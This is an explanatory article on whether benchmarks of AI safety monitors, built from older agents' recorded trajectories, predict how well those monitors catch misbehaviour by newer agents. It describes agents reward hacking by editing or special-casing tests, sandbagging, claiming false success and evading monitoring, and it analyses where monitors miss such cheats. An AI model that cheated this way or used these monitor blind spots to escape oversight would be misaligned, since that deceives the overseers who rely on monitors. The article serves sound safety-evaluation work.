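# Do safety monitors tested on old agents' recorded trajectories work on new agents?

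## Monitor benchmarks and the claim in question

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, edit files or send messages as well as reply in text. Companies that use agents often use a monitor to check them. The monitor is a classifier, usually another language model, that reads the agent's actions and flags misbehaviour. Researchers test monitors on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of old agent runs labelled harmful or harmless. But developers replace their agents every few months, so a monitor soon has to check agents that did not exist when researchers built the benchmark. How well the benchmark score predicts the monitor's performance on these newer agents is disputed.

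Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a project where one test, a small program that checks whether the code behaves as it should, is failing. The agent tries two repairs, and neither works. It then changes the expected answer in the test file so that the test passes, and reports the bug as fixed. A trajectory is the record of all this: the developer's instructions, the agent's reasoning where it is visible, its commands and edits, and the resulting output. A monitor reads all or part of the trajectory and scores how suspicious it is.

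*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave coding agents tasks whose tests contradicted the written specification, so an agent could pass only by cheating. It sorted the cheating into four methods. Some agents edited the tests. Others "special-cased" them, writing code that recognises the exact test and returns the answer needed to pass. A few redefined equality so that every comparison succeeds, or wrote code that tracks earlier calls and changes its answer on a later one.

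### When and what a monitor reads

Many monitors read transcripts of finished runs. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how AI companies use these monitors on their in-house agents and have human reviewers look at whatever the monitors flag. Such a monitor can expose the altered test but cannot prevent the edit. Other monitors judge each action before it runs. The classifier in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, and blocks commands that go beyond what the user authorised.

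Probes are small classifiers trained on a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to spot users seeking help with cyberattacks. Gemini computes the activations anyway, so running a probe takes almost no extra compute. But a new model has different activations and needs a new probe. In *Agent Safety From Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) avoid needing a new probe for each new agent by probing a separate, frozen model that processes the trajectory, whichever agent produced it.

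### What the scores measure

Suppose a benchmark holds 1,000 trajectories of coding agents faced with failing tests. The agent cheated in 100 of them, 80 times by editing the tests and 20 times by special-casing the test inputs. These 100 trajectories are the positives, and their share of the total, 10%, is the prevalence. The monitor gives each trajectory a score from 0 to 100.

| Trajectories | Score 0–29 | Score 30–69 | Score 70–100 | Total |
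|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive: agent edits the tests | 1 | 3 | 76 | 80 |
| Positive: agent special-cases the tests | 9 | 7 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless | 765 | 90 | 45 | 900 |
| All | 775 | 100 | 125 | 1,000 |

Someone has to choose a threshold, the score at which the monitor flags a trajectory. With the threshold at 70, the monitor flags 125 trajectories, of which 80 are positives. Its recall, the share of positives it flags, is 80 out of 100, or 80%, and its miss rate is the remaining 20%. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless trajectories it flags, is 45 out of 900, or 5%. Its precision, the share of flagged trajectories that are positives, is 80 out of 125, or 64%.

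Lowering the threshold to 30 raises recall to 90%, but the false positive rate triples to 15% and precision falls to 40%. Real monitors have the same trade-off. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models as monitors on paired harmful and harmless cases and found that, across most of them, fewer misses came with more false alarms.

AUROC does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive trajectory scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with a tie counting as half. Random scoring gets 0.5 and a perfect monitor gets 1. The table gives an AUROC of 0.91 if scores in the same column count as ties. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested monitors on MALT, a collection of labelled agent runs. The best reached an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking (cheating on the task) and 0.91 for sandbagging (underperforming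 on purpose). At a false positive rate of 5%, the best monitors caught 80% to 90% of the positives.

Every one of these measures is an average over the trajectories in the test set. Recall averages a yes or no over the 100 positives, the false positive rate does so over the 900 harmless trajectories, and precision over the 125 flagged ones. AUROC is an average over all 90,000 pairs of a positive and a harmless trajectory. An average depends on what goes into it. The monitor in the table catches 95% of the test edits and only 20% of the special-casing, and its recall is those two figures weighted by how common each cheat is:

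recall = 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.80

AUROC is likewise higher for test edits (0.97) than for special-casing (0.70). On an agent that only special-cases, the same monitor with the same threshold has a recall of 20%.

Published results show this effect. Zhong and colleagues gave two language models the same monitoring prompt, and the models caught 86–89% of the cheating on short programming problems but 42–65% on tasks from large software projects. Anthropic tested the same classifier on two sets of cases, and it missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. The second rate is based on nine misses, so its margin of error is wide (very roughly 9% to 30%), but even the low end is above the 5.7% miss rate on synthetic cases.

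### Why researchers reuse old recordings

Labels take the most work to produce in a benchmark. When METR put MALT together, it had already begun using monitors but had no reliable labels to check them against, and getting them required manually reviewing 2,690 runs. Once such labels exist, anyone can test a new monitor on the stored text without running an agent, and can repeat the test later on the same material. Monitors can also be compared fairly on identical cases. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) ran 17 monitors over the same 1,000 trajectories, so a gap between two of them cannot come from one having been given easier cases. Tests on live agents lack these advantages because the agents act differently on every run, may misbehave too rarely to fill a test set, and can do real damage when they misbehave.

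Reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, has standard terms for what the reuse involves. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes an agent as following a policy, the rule by which it picks its next action from what it has seen so far. For a language-model agent the model, its instructions and the surrounding software together fix the policy, and a change to any of them makes a new one. The policy need not settle on a single action, so it is best thought of as giving each possible next action a probability. The probability of a whole trajectory is then a product in which the agent and its environment take turns:

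P(trajectory) = π(a₁ | h₀) × e(o₁ | h₀, a₁) × π(a₂ | h₁) × e(o₂ | h₁, a₂) × …

Here π is the policy, e the environment, a an action, o the output that comes back, and h everything that has happened so far. Two agents given the same task on the same computer share all the e terms and differ in the π terms. Recall for a given agent is therefore

recall(π) = sum over positive trajectories of P(trajectory | π, positive) × flag(trajectory)

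where flag is 1 if the monitor flags the trajectory and 0 if it does not. Swapping the agent leaves flag untouched, as long as the monitor reads only the trajectory, and changes the weights.

*Robust On-Policy Sampling for Data-Efficient Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls data on-policy when the policy being evaluated produced them, and off-policy otherwise. For monitors, trajectories are on-policy when the target agent (the one the monitor will watch) produces them while acting as it will in use. Recordings of an earlier source agent are off-policy, and so are trajectories that a person or another model wrote from scratch. The target agent's own runs are also off-policy if a researcher told it to misbehave, because the instruction changed the policy.

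### The argument

The case against trusting an old score for a new agent has four premises.

1. A benchmark score is an average over the source agents' trajectories.
2. The monitor's performance in use is an average over the target agent's trajectories.
3. The two sets of trajectories differ in ways that affect the monitor.
4. Old recordings alone cannot correct for the difference.

Therefore the old score is not an estimate of how the monitor will perform on the new agent.

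Premises 1 and 2 follow from the definitions, and nobody contests them, but premises 3 and 4 are disputed. The conclusion leaves open whether the monitor will do worse on a new agent, which might cheat more clumsily than the old ones and be easier to catch. Some of the people who publish scores already accept a version of this conclusion. METR, for example, considers a strong result on MALT neither sufficient nor necessary for detecting real-world risks, partly because the natural examples are few and the prompted ones may lack realism.

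*Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) analysed 143,209 runs from 125 agent configurations. Agents that solved about the same share of tasks could still differ substantially in how they searched, edited and tested code, enough for a behavioural profile to identify the agent. Agents also cheat in different ways. On one set of impossible tasks, Zhong and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four cheating methods more than 14% of the time, while Anthropic's Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their cheats. That difference would matter a great deal for the monitor in the table. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) points out that some errors arise only in situations created by a model's own earlier steps, so there is also reason to expect failures that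 no prepared recording contains.

Showing that new agents behave differently is not enough to establish premise 3, though. An agent that searches the project for longer before editing the test still makes the same edit, so the extra searching doesn't affect a monitor that looks for the edit. Some evidence suggests that the drop in performance on a new agent can be modest. *Divergent Paths* (2026) reports on a system that scores trajectories by how likely they are to succeed. On a model absent from its training data, the system reached an average AUROC of 0.795 after training on one other model and 0.835 after training on two, against about 0.86 on models it had seen. This result applies only loosely to monitors, because the system predicts success rather than misbehaviour and all the models worked on the same tasks. But it does make premise 3 a question of how much worse a particular monitor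 performs on a particular agent, which can't be determined just from the fact that agents differ.

Premise 4 depends on the word "alone". Statisticians have long used records made under one policy to estimate how another would perform, in fields such as online advertising and robotics, because trying out the new policy can be expensive or dangerous. These methods are called off-policy evaluation, and *Minimax Off-Policy Evaluation for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) is one of many works on them. If they work for monitors, premise 3 could be true and the conclusion still false. The table illustrates the difficulty. If the monitor still caught each kind of cheat as often as before, anyone who knew how often the new agent special-cases could put that share into the recall formula and get a corrected figure. But the old recordings do not contain that share, because it is a fact about the new agent.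 The table also has no row to reweight for a cheat that no source agent ever tried.

### Level, ranking and threshold

People take different kinds of information from a benchmark, and the argument may hold for one kind and fail for another. One kind is the level of a score, meaning the number itself, such as a recall of 80%. A company needs the level to state how much misbehaviour its monitor will miss, but the level is also the kind of information most vulnerable to a change of agent. In August 2026, Anthropic made its action-blocking classifier the default on several subscription plans. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gave the classifier's miss rate on synthetic attacks as 7% and warned that the figure "should not be taken as the miss rate on real traffic".

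The main hope for old benchmarks is that they still rank monitors correctly for new agents, though this is not a safe assumption. A correct ranking is enough to choose between two monitors, even if a new agent lowers the recall of both by fifteen points. But rankings can differ between benchmarks. Jiao and Anderson compared existing safety classifiers on six trajectory benchmarks using macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that combines precision and recall and gives harmful and harmless cases equal weight. A classifier called AgentDoG scored higher than LlamaGuard3 on R-Judge (92.7 to 66.3) but lower on trajectories from the AgentDojo environment (48.2 to 62.5). Those benchmarks differ in their tasks and kinds of harm as well as in their source agents, so the reversal does not show how changing only the agent would affect the ranking.

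A threshold can fail even when the ranking of monitors and the AUROC both hold up. If a new agent writes longer and odder-looking commands, the monitor in the table might give each of its trajectories ten points more than it would have given an old agent's. The order of the trajectories and the AUROC would stay the same, but a threshold of 70 would now flag everything that would once have scored 60 or more, and false alarms would rise. Kramár and colleagues allow for this in their tests by choosing thresholds on data that differ in kind from the test data, so their error rates include some of the errors that a badly placed threshold causes. Of the three, the threshold is probably the easiest to repair. If nearly all of a new agent's runs are harmless, a sample of them is enough to reset the false positive rate, whereas measuring recall again requires harmful ones.

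## Where recorded misbehaviour comes from

The examples of misbehaviour in monitor benchmarks come from three sources. Researchers find some in ordinary runs, where an agent misbehaved without anyone asking it to. They elicit others by telling an agent to misbehave. The rest are synthetic, meaning a person or a language model wrote the trajectory or altered an existing one to add the misbehaviour.

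Suppose researchers want recordings of an agent changing the expected answer in a failing test. They can search thousands of old runs for examples, instruct an agent to do it, or take a run that ended in an honest repair and rewrite the last few steps. All three trajectories might contain the same edit, but the surrounding text would differ, and a monitor reads that text too.

### Misbehaviour found in ordinary runs

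A natural positive is a case of misbehaviour found in an ordinary run. It preserves when and how the agent itself chose to misbehave, along with whatever it wrote at the time. Nobody can read every run, so researchers collect only the cases that some search method finds, which distorts the sample.

MALT, which METR released in October 2025, is a collection of 10,919 labelled trajectories from 21 models on 403 software and research tasks, mostly tasks that METR uses to measure what models can do. To find reward hacking, METR looked for anomalous scores, searched the text for words such as "cheating", "exploit" and "hack", and had a model classify some transcripts. People reviewed every reward-hacking trajectory before METR included it. This produced 103 natural examples of reward hacking, 32 of agents giving up early, 15 of agents reasoning about features of the task, and 34 of other behaviour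 such as hardcoding answers. METR also looked for natural sandbagging other than giving up early and found none.

A cheat that earned an unremarkable score and never used a telltale word had little chance of getting into the collection. If such cheats are also harder for monitors to catch, recall on the collected cases will overstate recall on all cheats. Suppose agents cheat 200 times and the search finds 100 of the cheats. A monitor that catches 87 of those and 50 of the other 100 has a recall of 87% on the benchmark but about 69% across all 200. No one can measure this gap for MALT, because the cheats the search missed are unknown. METR warns that the frequencies in MALT are not meaningful as base rates.

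It helps to find positives without using the monitor being tested. In one MALT run, an agent asked to speed up some code replaced the clock function, which made elapsed time look a thousand times shorter. METR describes this as an obvious case. OpenAI's o4-mini, acting as the monitor, gave it a score of 0 and praised the "valid algorithmic optimizations". If METR had relied on o4-mini to collect its positives, it would have counted this run as harmless.

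Natural runs can still differ from real use. METR's agents worked on test tasks, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* instead examined 8,600 real coding transcripts from SWE-chat, a public dataset, partly to avoid this problem.

### Misbehaviour on instruction

Elicitation can supply examples when natural cases are scarce. For MALT, METR wrote system prompts, which are instructions given before the task, telling a model to underperform in particular ways and to avoid getting caught in its code or outputs. The 1,505 resulting runs consist of 445 of sabotage, 419 of refusing tasks, 268 of reasoning about the task, 223 of solving only part of a problem and 150 of imitating a weaker model. All come from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which METR chose because Anthropic exposed the model's raw reasoning and because it followed these prompts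 far more consistently than DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen models did. Prompting models to reward hack did not work very well, so MALT's reward-hacking examples are all natural.

Elicited runs preserve a good deal. A real model chose the actions and real software produced the outputs. But even if the model is the one the monitor will watch, with the same weights (the numbers it learned in training), the runs are off-policy because the instructions differ. Suppose an agent with ordinary instructions edits the tests in 2% of runs and special-cases them in 1%. Told to pass by any means, the same model might edit the tests in 60% of runs and special-case them in 5%. The example monitor from the previous section caught 95% of test edits and 20% of special-casing, so its recall would be

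ordinary instructions: (2 × 0.95 + 1 × 0.20) / 3 = 0.70

told to cheat: (60 × 0.95 + 5 × 0.20) / 65 = 0.89

These rates are invented, and a different prompt could lower recall instead. Deleting the prompt from the record does not help, because the model chose its actions while it could see the prompt.

The prompt also shows up in the agent's reasoning, where Claude often mentioned that the user had told it to sabotage the task. METR therefore had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, edit out these mentions. In one run, "Since I'm supposed to sabotage this task" became "I want to sabotage this task". METR put every reasoning trace in the dataset through the same procedure so that signs of editing would not identify the prompted runs, and it found no incorrect edits when it checked a hundred runs. But the edit replaces a mention of an instruction with a statement of intent. An agent with its own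 reasons for underperforming might never write such a statement, and a monitor that relies on it would do worse on that agent than on MALT.

*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) gives some idea of how large these traces can be. It uses Terminal-Wrench, a public collection of command-line runs in which agents were told to cheat. Its makers released each successful hack in several versions. The first keeps the instruction, and a classifier that only checked which words appeared in the first two steps could detect the hacks with an AUROC of about 0.97. In the second, a language model removed the instruction and any explicit references to hacking in the agent's messages, but left the commands unchanged. At a 5% false positive rate, language-model monitors caught 82% of the hacks in the first version and 62% in the second. The 20-point difference must come from the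 wording, since the commands are identical.

Using a word search and a language model, Belenky and colleagues flagged 1,246 of the second version's 3,632 trajectories (34.3%) as still referring to the assignment, with phrases such as "authorized Red Team QA Agent". Harmless trajectories also contain such references. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave a median suspicion score of 0.05 out of 1 to honest runs by agents that nobody had told to cheat, and 0.94 to runs by agents that were told to cheat but did not produce a successful hack. Some of the agents in the second group may have tried to cheat and failed, but about half solved the task legitimately. Belenky and colleagues attribute the high scores to talk of the assignment in the agents' reasoning.

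### What MALT's scores combine

The best monitors' AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.91 on MALT were measured on the human-reviewed part of the data. At a 5% false positive rate, recall was 87% for reward hacking and 78% for sandbagging. METR does not report separate results for natural and prompted runs. The closest substitute is to compare these two behaviours, because the reward-hacking positives are all natural and the sandbagging positives are nearly all prompted.

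That comparison can't isolate the effect of prompting, because the kind of misbehaviour and the source agents also change. Sandbagging may be harder to spot whether or not the agent was prompted to do it, since a deliberately weak answer can look like an honest failure. When METR hid the agents' reasoning from the monitor, it detected sandbagging less well, but its detection of reward hacking barely changed (only 45 of the reward-hacking runs had visible reasoning to hide). So the sandbagging score depends partly on reasoning that Claude Sonnet 4 had edited.

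The reward-hacking score has a different weakness in that it doesn't show how recall varied between agents. Some runs carry two labels, so the 103 examples come from 98 runs, 44 of them by OpenAI's o3. A recall of 87% on 98 runs means the monitor missed about 13. Recall on o3 could be anywhere from 70%, if all 13 were o3's, to 100%, if none were. Recall on the other agents combined would be 100% in the first case and 76% in the second. Sampling error alone gives the overall 87% a range of roughly 79% to 92%.

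Of the 1,014 MALT runs that people confirmed as benign, 988 come from Claude Opus 4 or Claude Sonnet 4 and none from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A monitor trained on MALT could therefore separate sandbagging from honest work just by recognising how Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes. MALT also includes 1,801 presumed benign runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet that could fill the gap, but nobody has reviewed them. The problem matters less for METR's own tests, which prompted general-purpose models without training them on the data.

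METR acknowledges most of these limits. It says that the prompted examples are often obvious, that agents could be much sneakier with more elicitation effort, and that accuracy on MALT may therefore overestimate true performance. It also says that this kind of monitoring should probably not be relied on to catch sandbagging, because some sandbagging leaves no trace in the transcript. A high AUROC on MALT is decent evidence that a monitor can recognise fairly open misbehaviour by 2024 and 2025 models, but weak evidence that it can catch an agent that hides what it is doing.

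These distinctions are easily lost when other people reuse the data. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combines reward-hacking data from eleven public datasets. Its MALT portion includes 286 "hacking" runs with any of four labels, one of which is sabotage. Every sabotage run in MALT is prompted. Only 126 natural runs in MALT carry any of the other three labels, so at least 160 of the 286 must be prompted sabotage, by a single model. The benchmark's reward-hacking score for MALT is therefore based mostly on prompted cases, while METR's own reward-hacking score includes none.

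Quan and colleagues tested several language models as monitors. Of those with results on every source, the four strongest were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on MALT and TRACE, two sets of long tool-use trajectories, than on the other sources. A weaker model, GPT-5 Nano, was 9.4 points more accurate on them. Quan and colleagues describe the gap only as an association, because length, tools, elicitation and labelling method all change together between these sources.

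### Trajectories written or altered by a model

Synthetic trajectories give researchers the most control. Li and colleagues had a language model write all of ATBench. For each trajectory, they first sampled a source of risk, a way of failing and a kind of harm, and drew candidate tools from a pool of 2,084. A planner then set out the user's request, the steps, the point where the danger enters and whether the run should end safely. Other components used this plan to write the user's message, the tool calls, the tool outputs and the agent's replies. In one trajectory, a user asks an agent to pay a supplier called Acme Vendor Solutions. The lookup tool returns an account in the name of Global Payouts Inc, and the agent sends the money anyway.

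The method can cover harms that might take years to turn up in ordinary runs. It also yields matched safe and unsafe versions of the same scenario, which makes it harder for a monitor to succeed by recognising the topic. However, no working agent produced any of the behaviour. An agent in use chooses each action before the run's ending is fixed, whereas ATBench's generator had the ending before it wrote the first step. One model, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, generated both the actions and the tool outputs, so the agent's terms and the environment's terms in the formula for a trajectory's probability both come from the generator.

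Li and colleagues used automatic filters to remove malformed tool calls and implausible runs. Five reviewers from their own team then audited all 1,000 trajectories. Two people checked each one independently, and a third settled disagreements. The reviewers changed the safe or unsafe verdict on only 5 trajectories, but made 165 corrections to the finer labels for the source of risk, the failure and the harm. The final set has 503 safe and 497 unsafe trajectories. The audit is good evidence that the verdicts match the text of the trajectories, but it can't show that a real agent would produce that text.

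Two other checks bear on realism. Three graduate students rated a sample of 50 trajectories at 4.09 out of 5 on average. They rated the user requests lower than the tool definitions, probably because generated users tend to put everything into one message. Li and colleagues trained a small model on 2,000 further trajectories from the same generator. Its accuracy on R-Judge, a benchmark they describe as built from real agent records, rose from 81.0% to 87.6%, so the synthetic failures evidently share something with real ones. But data that is useful for training can still give the wrong error rate in a test, and Li and colleagues caution that ATBench's distribution differs from that of deployed agents.

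Altering recorded trajectories is a milder form of synthesis. METR had a model rewrite the reasoning in the MALT dataset to be shorter, vaguer, in mixed languages or full of irrelevant detail, and monitors did about as well on the rewritten versions as on the originals. This is only partly reassuring, because the instructions for the vague version told the model to keep any statement about sabotaging the task, so the most incriminating content remained.

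Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *HINTBench*, inserted failures into complete safe trajectories. They had a model write safe runs from 30 hand-built scenarios, such as banking and travel booking. They then changed an action, a tool call or a report at one to three points in a run and had the model rewrite the rest to fit. In one case, an email tool returns a connection error and the agent tells the user that the message was sent. Three annotators judged 1,147 candidates, and only those that all three accepted could enter the benchmark. This makes the labels dependable but excludes the 331 candidates on which the annotators disagreed, and a monitor in use will encounter ambiguous cases too.

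The synthetic part of HINTBench has 400 risky and 136 safe trajectories. The best monitor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached a macro-F1 of 80.3 on complete runs. Wang and colleagues then cut off each risky run just after its first risky action, which is roughly what a monitor would see if it had to step in early. The best score on these partial runs was 64.4. With equal numbers of risky and safe runs, the best score on complete runs was 84.0, so the change in the proportion of risky runs does not explain the drop. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 87.5% of the complete risky runs and 40% of the partial ones, although its false positive rate also fell, from 24% to 6.5%. Complete runs give a monitor more evidence because they contain later consequences and sometimes a second or third failure. A monitor's score on finished recordings is therefore a poor guide to how well it would block actions as they happen,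 even for the same agent.

HINTBench also includes 60 trajectories, 30 risky and 30 safe, that Wang and colleagues reconstructed from patterns in internal audits of office agents. They are closer to real use than the benchmark's other trajectories, though they are rewritten cases, not raw logs. Monitors rank differently on them than on the other trajectories. The false positive rates below are calculated from the published scores.

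| Monitor | Macro-F1, synthetic | Macro-F1, reconstructed | False positive rate, synthetic | False positive rate, reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.3 | 67.2 | 24% | 50% (15 of 30) |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.4 | 78.2 | 40% | 30% (9 of 30) |
| ShieldAgent | 53.2 | 78.0 | 74% | 33% (10 of 30) |

ShieldAgent, a model built specifically to check agents, is far behind the best monitors on the synthetic runs but level with them on the reconstructed ones. The two general-purpose models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, switch places, but recall explains little of the change. Each caught about 86% to 88% of the risky synthetic runs and 26 of the 30 risky reconstructed ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell behind because it flagged six more of the safe reconstructed runs than GPT-5.5 did. Six runs are too few to establish which monitor is better, and Wang and colleagues say that the subset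 is too small for a stable ranking. ShieldAgent's improvement is large enough that it is probably not due to chance. Both changes came mostly from results on the safe runs, so the origin of those runs deserves as much attention as that of the risky ones.

### A provenance checklist

Some benchmark makers already record where each trajectory came from. Quan and colleagues note for each entry whether the misbehaviour was natural or elicited, how someone verified the label, which model wrote the response and whether it involved tool use. To judge whether a score might hold for a new agent, a reader needs somewhat more than that:

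1. Source agents and dates. Which model version produced each trajectory, with what surrounding software, and when? The answer should cover positives and harmless runs separately. It is only because METR published counts by model and label that anyone can see how much of MALT's reward hacking is o3's.
2. Instructions. What did the agent have in front of it, including any prompt to misbehave? If someone later removed or reworded part of the record, what did they change, and in which trajectories?
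3. Tools. Which tools could the agent use, and did real software or a language model produce their outputs? Does the monitor see the whole run or only the part before a given action?
4. Selection. How did researchers find or make the positives, where did the harmless runs come from, and what did they leave out? Quan and colleagues excluded trajectories longer than 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) from their main tests. All 153 exclusions came from MALT, more than a quarter of the trajectories they had taken from it.
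5. Labelling. Who or what assigned the labels, what evidence did they have, and how often are they wrong? METR estimates that 6% of MALT's 8,229 unreviewed "benign" runs are mislabelled. A perfect monitor would flag those runs and appear to have a false positive rate of about 6%, which is already more than the 5% that METR says it has the staff to review.

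## Changes in how often and in what ways agents misbehave

Even a benchmark with accurate labels and a well-documented history can give the wrong figures for a new agent. The new agent may misbehave more or less often than the source agents did, which changes the prevalence. It may also misbehave in different ways, which changes the failure mix, the share of each kind of misbehaviour among the positives. A change in prevalence alone affects precision but not recall, while a change in the failure mix can affect both.

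### When only the rate changes

Suppose a new agent cheats in the same ways as the old one, and its honest work looks the same, but it cheats a tenth as often. Recall stays the same because it depends only on the positives, and there are now fewer of them but of the same kinds. The false positive rate depends only on the harmless runs, so it stays the same too. AUROC compares one positive with one harmless run at a time, so the number of each makes no difference. Precision does change, because flagged runs come from both groups. As a share of all runs, the correct flags are recall × prevalence and the false alarms are false positive rate × (1 − prevalence), so

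precision = recall × prevalence / (recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

Take a monitor with a recall of 85% and a false positive rate of 5%, close to the best results on MALT. How precise it is depends heavily on the agent. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security startup launched in December 2026, reports how often each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 test scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives Gray Swan's figures for other models, including 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. If the monitor had the same recall and false positive rate on all three agents, 10,000 runs of each would give these results:

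| Agent | Prevalence | Cheats flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 68 of 80 | 496 of 9,920 | 12% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 349 of 410 | 480 of 9,590 | 42% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 5,338 of 6,280 | 186 of 3,720 | 97% |

A flag from this monitor multiplies the odds that a run is a positive by 17 (0.85 divided by 0.05), whatever the prevalence. For GPT-6.2 Astra, those odds start at about 1 to 124, so most flags are still false alarms. The false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.7% for half the flags to be correct at the same recall.

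The same monitor therefore looks worse when the agent behaves better. Faisal reports a cheating rate of 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 and 4.1% for its successor, Claude Opus 5.5. If a company upgraded, the monitor's precision would fall from 74% to 42%, and its reviewers might well conclude that the monitor had broken. The size of the fall is uncertain, because Gray Swan's confidence interval for Opus 5.5's cheating rate runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, which corresponds to a precision of 17% to 59%.

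All these prevalences come from test scenarios, and other tests give different rates. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of runs on the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity evaluations, and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. In real coding sessions, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe cases of agents evading monitoring in around 2% of sessions and severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success in around another 2%. At a prevalence of 2%, the monitor in the table would have a precision of 26%.

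Even a single model can misbehave more or less often depending on its surroundings. In the experiments in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026), agents could see one another's work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If copied cheats are as easy to catch as original ones, the example monitor would have a precision of 93% on agents with a cheating neighbour and 26% on the rest.

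Many benchmarks contain about as many misbehaving runs as harmless ones, which makes a monitor's precision (the share of its flags that are correct) look far better than it will be in use. In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) tested monitors on 108 "rogue" coding runs and 108 clean ones. GPT-4o and Claude 3 wrote all of these runs from a catalogue of 127 incident patterns, such as an agent leaking passwords or installing a hidden way back into a system. A monitor built on GPT-4.1-mini caught 95.4% of the rogue runs and flagged 5.6% of the clean ones, so its precision was about 94%. Felicia and colleagues projected that this would fall to 60% if only 8.1% of runs were rogue, as in their larger test set.

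StaticGuard, which searches for 847 suspicious text patterns, caught 86.1% of the rogue runs but also flagged 77.8% of the clean ones. The same projection gives it a precision of only 8.9%, compared with 8.1% for flagging every run.

Felicia and colleagues also varied the share of rogue runs in their data from 2% to 20%, and the false positive rates did not change. This was inevitable, because the clean runs being flagged were of the same kinds each time. With real agents, the kinds of runs may change along with the share that are rogue. When developers train an agent to cheat less, they may remove the blatant cheats first, because those are the ones they can find and penalise. The remaining cheats would then be harder to catch on average, and recall would fall along with prevalence.

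### When the failure mix changes

The earlier recall calculation for two kinds of cheat extends to any number of types, as long as each positive belongs to exactly one:

recall = sum over types of (share of positives of that type × recall on that type)

Consider a monitor that catches 95% of cheats in which the agent edits the tests, 70% of those in which it redefines equality, and 30% of those in which it special-cases the test inputs. On an old agent whose cheats divide 80/15/5 among these types, its recall is

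0.80 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.88

On a new agent whose cheats divide 20/40/40, it is

0.20 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.59

The monitor still catches each type at the same rate as before. The shares are invented, but they resemble the difference Zhong and colleagues found between Claude models and GPT-5. AUROC would fall too, for the same reason.

Statisticians call this kind of change covariate shift. Let x be a trajectory and y its correct label, positive or harmless. Going from an old agent to a new one is a covariate shift if

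P_new(x) differs from P_old(x), but P_new(y | x) = P_old(y | x) for every x

With a new agent, some trajectories become more common and others rarer, but the correct label for any given trajectory stays the same. For example, changing the expected answer in a test to hide a bug is cheating whichever agent does it. The monitor's verdict on a given trajectory doesn't change either, so reweighting the old recordings looks like a promising fix.

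A change in prevalence alone is also a covariate shift if x determines the label. If honest and dishonest runs can have the same x, a change in prevalence also changes the fraction of runs with that x that are dishonest, so it is not a covariate shift.

The recall formula bounds a monitor's recall even when the mix of misbehavior is unknown. For the monitor above, recall must lie between 30% and 95%, the lowest and highest figures for a single type. For some monitors the lowest figure is zero. ConstraintGuard, a monitor in *StepShield* that enforces fixed rules about files, networks and processes, caught 24% of the rogue runs overall but none in which the agent gave itself extra permissions or misused computing resources. Those two categories made up about a third of the rogue runs. ConstraintGuard would catch nothing on an agent that misbehaved only in those two ways, and about 36% of rogue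 runs on an agent that never did either.

Even these limits hold only if the list of types is complete and recall within each type is stable. Suppose 20% of a new agent's cheats are of a type that no source agent ever tried, and the monitor catches 88% of the rest. Its overall recall could be anything from 70% to 90%, depending on how many of the new type it catches. Recall within a type can also change, because a label such as "edits the tests" covers both deleting a test and slightly loosening its error tolerance. An agent that switched from deleting tests to loosening them would have the same mix of labeled types but might be much harder to catch.

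Changing agents' instructions, without retraining them, can alter both how often they cheat and how they do it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. With instructions that forbade cheating and warned of the consequences, the rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. The cheating that remained shifted from searching the web for published solutions towards probing the infrastructure that ran the test.

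Suppose such a shift lowered a monitor's recall from 88% to 59%, and the number of cheats in 1,000 runs fell from 330 to 85. The monitor would catch 50 cheats instead of 290, and miss 35 instead of 40. Anyone who counted only the caught cheats would think the problem had shrunk by five-sixths, even though the amount of undetected cheating had hardly changed.

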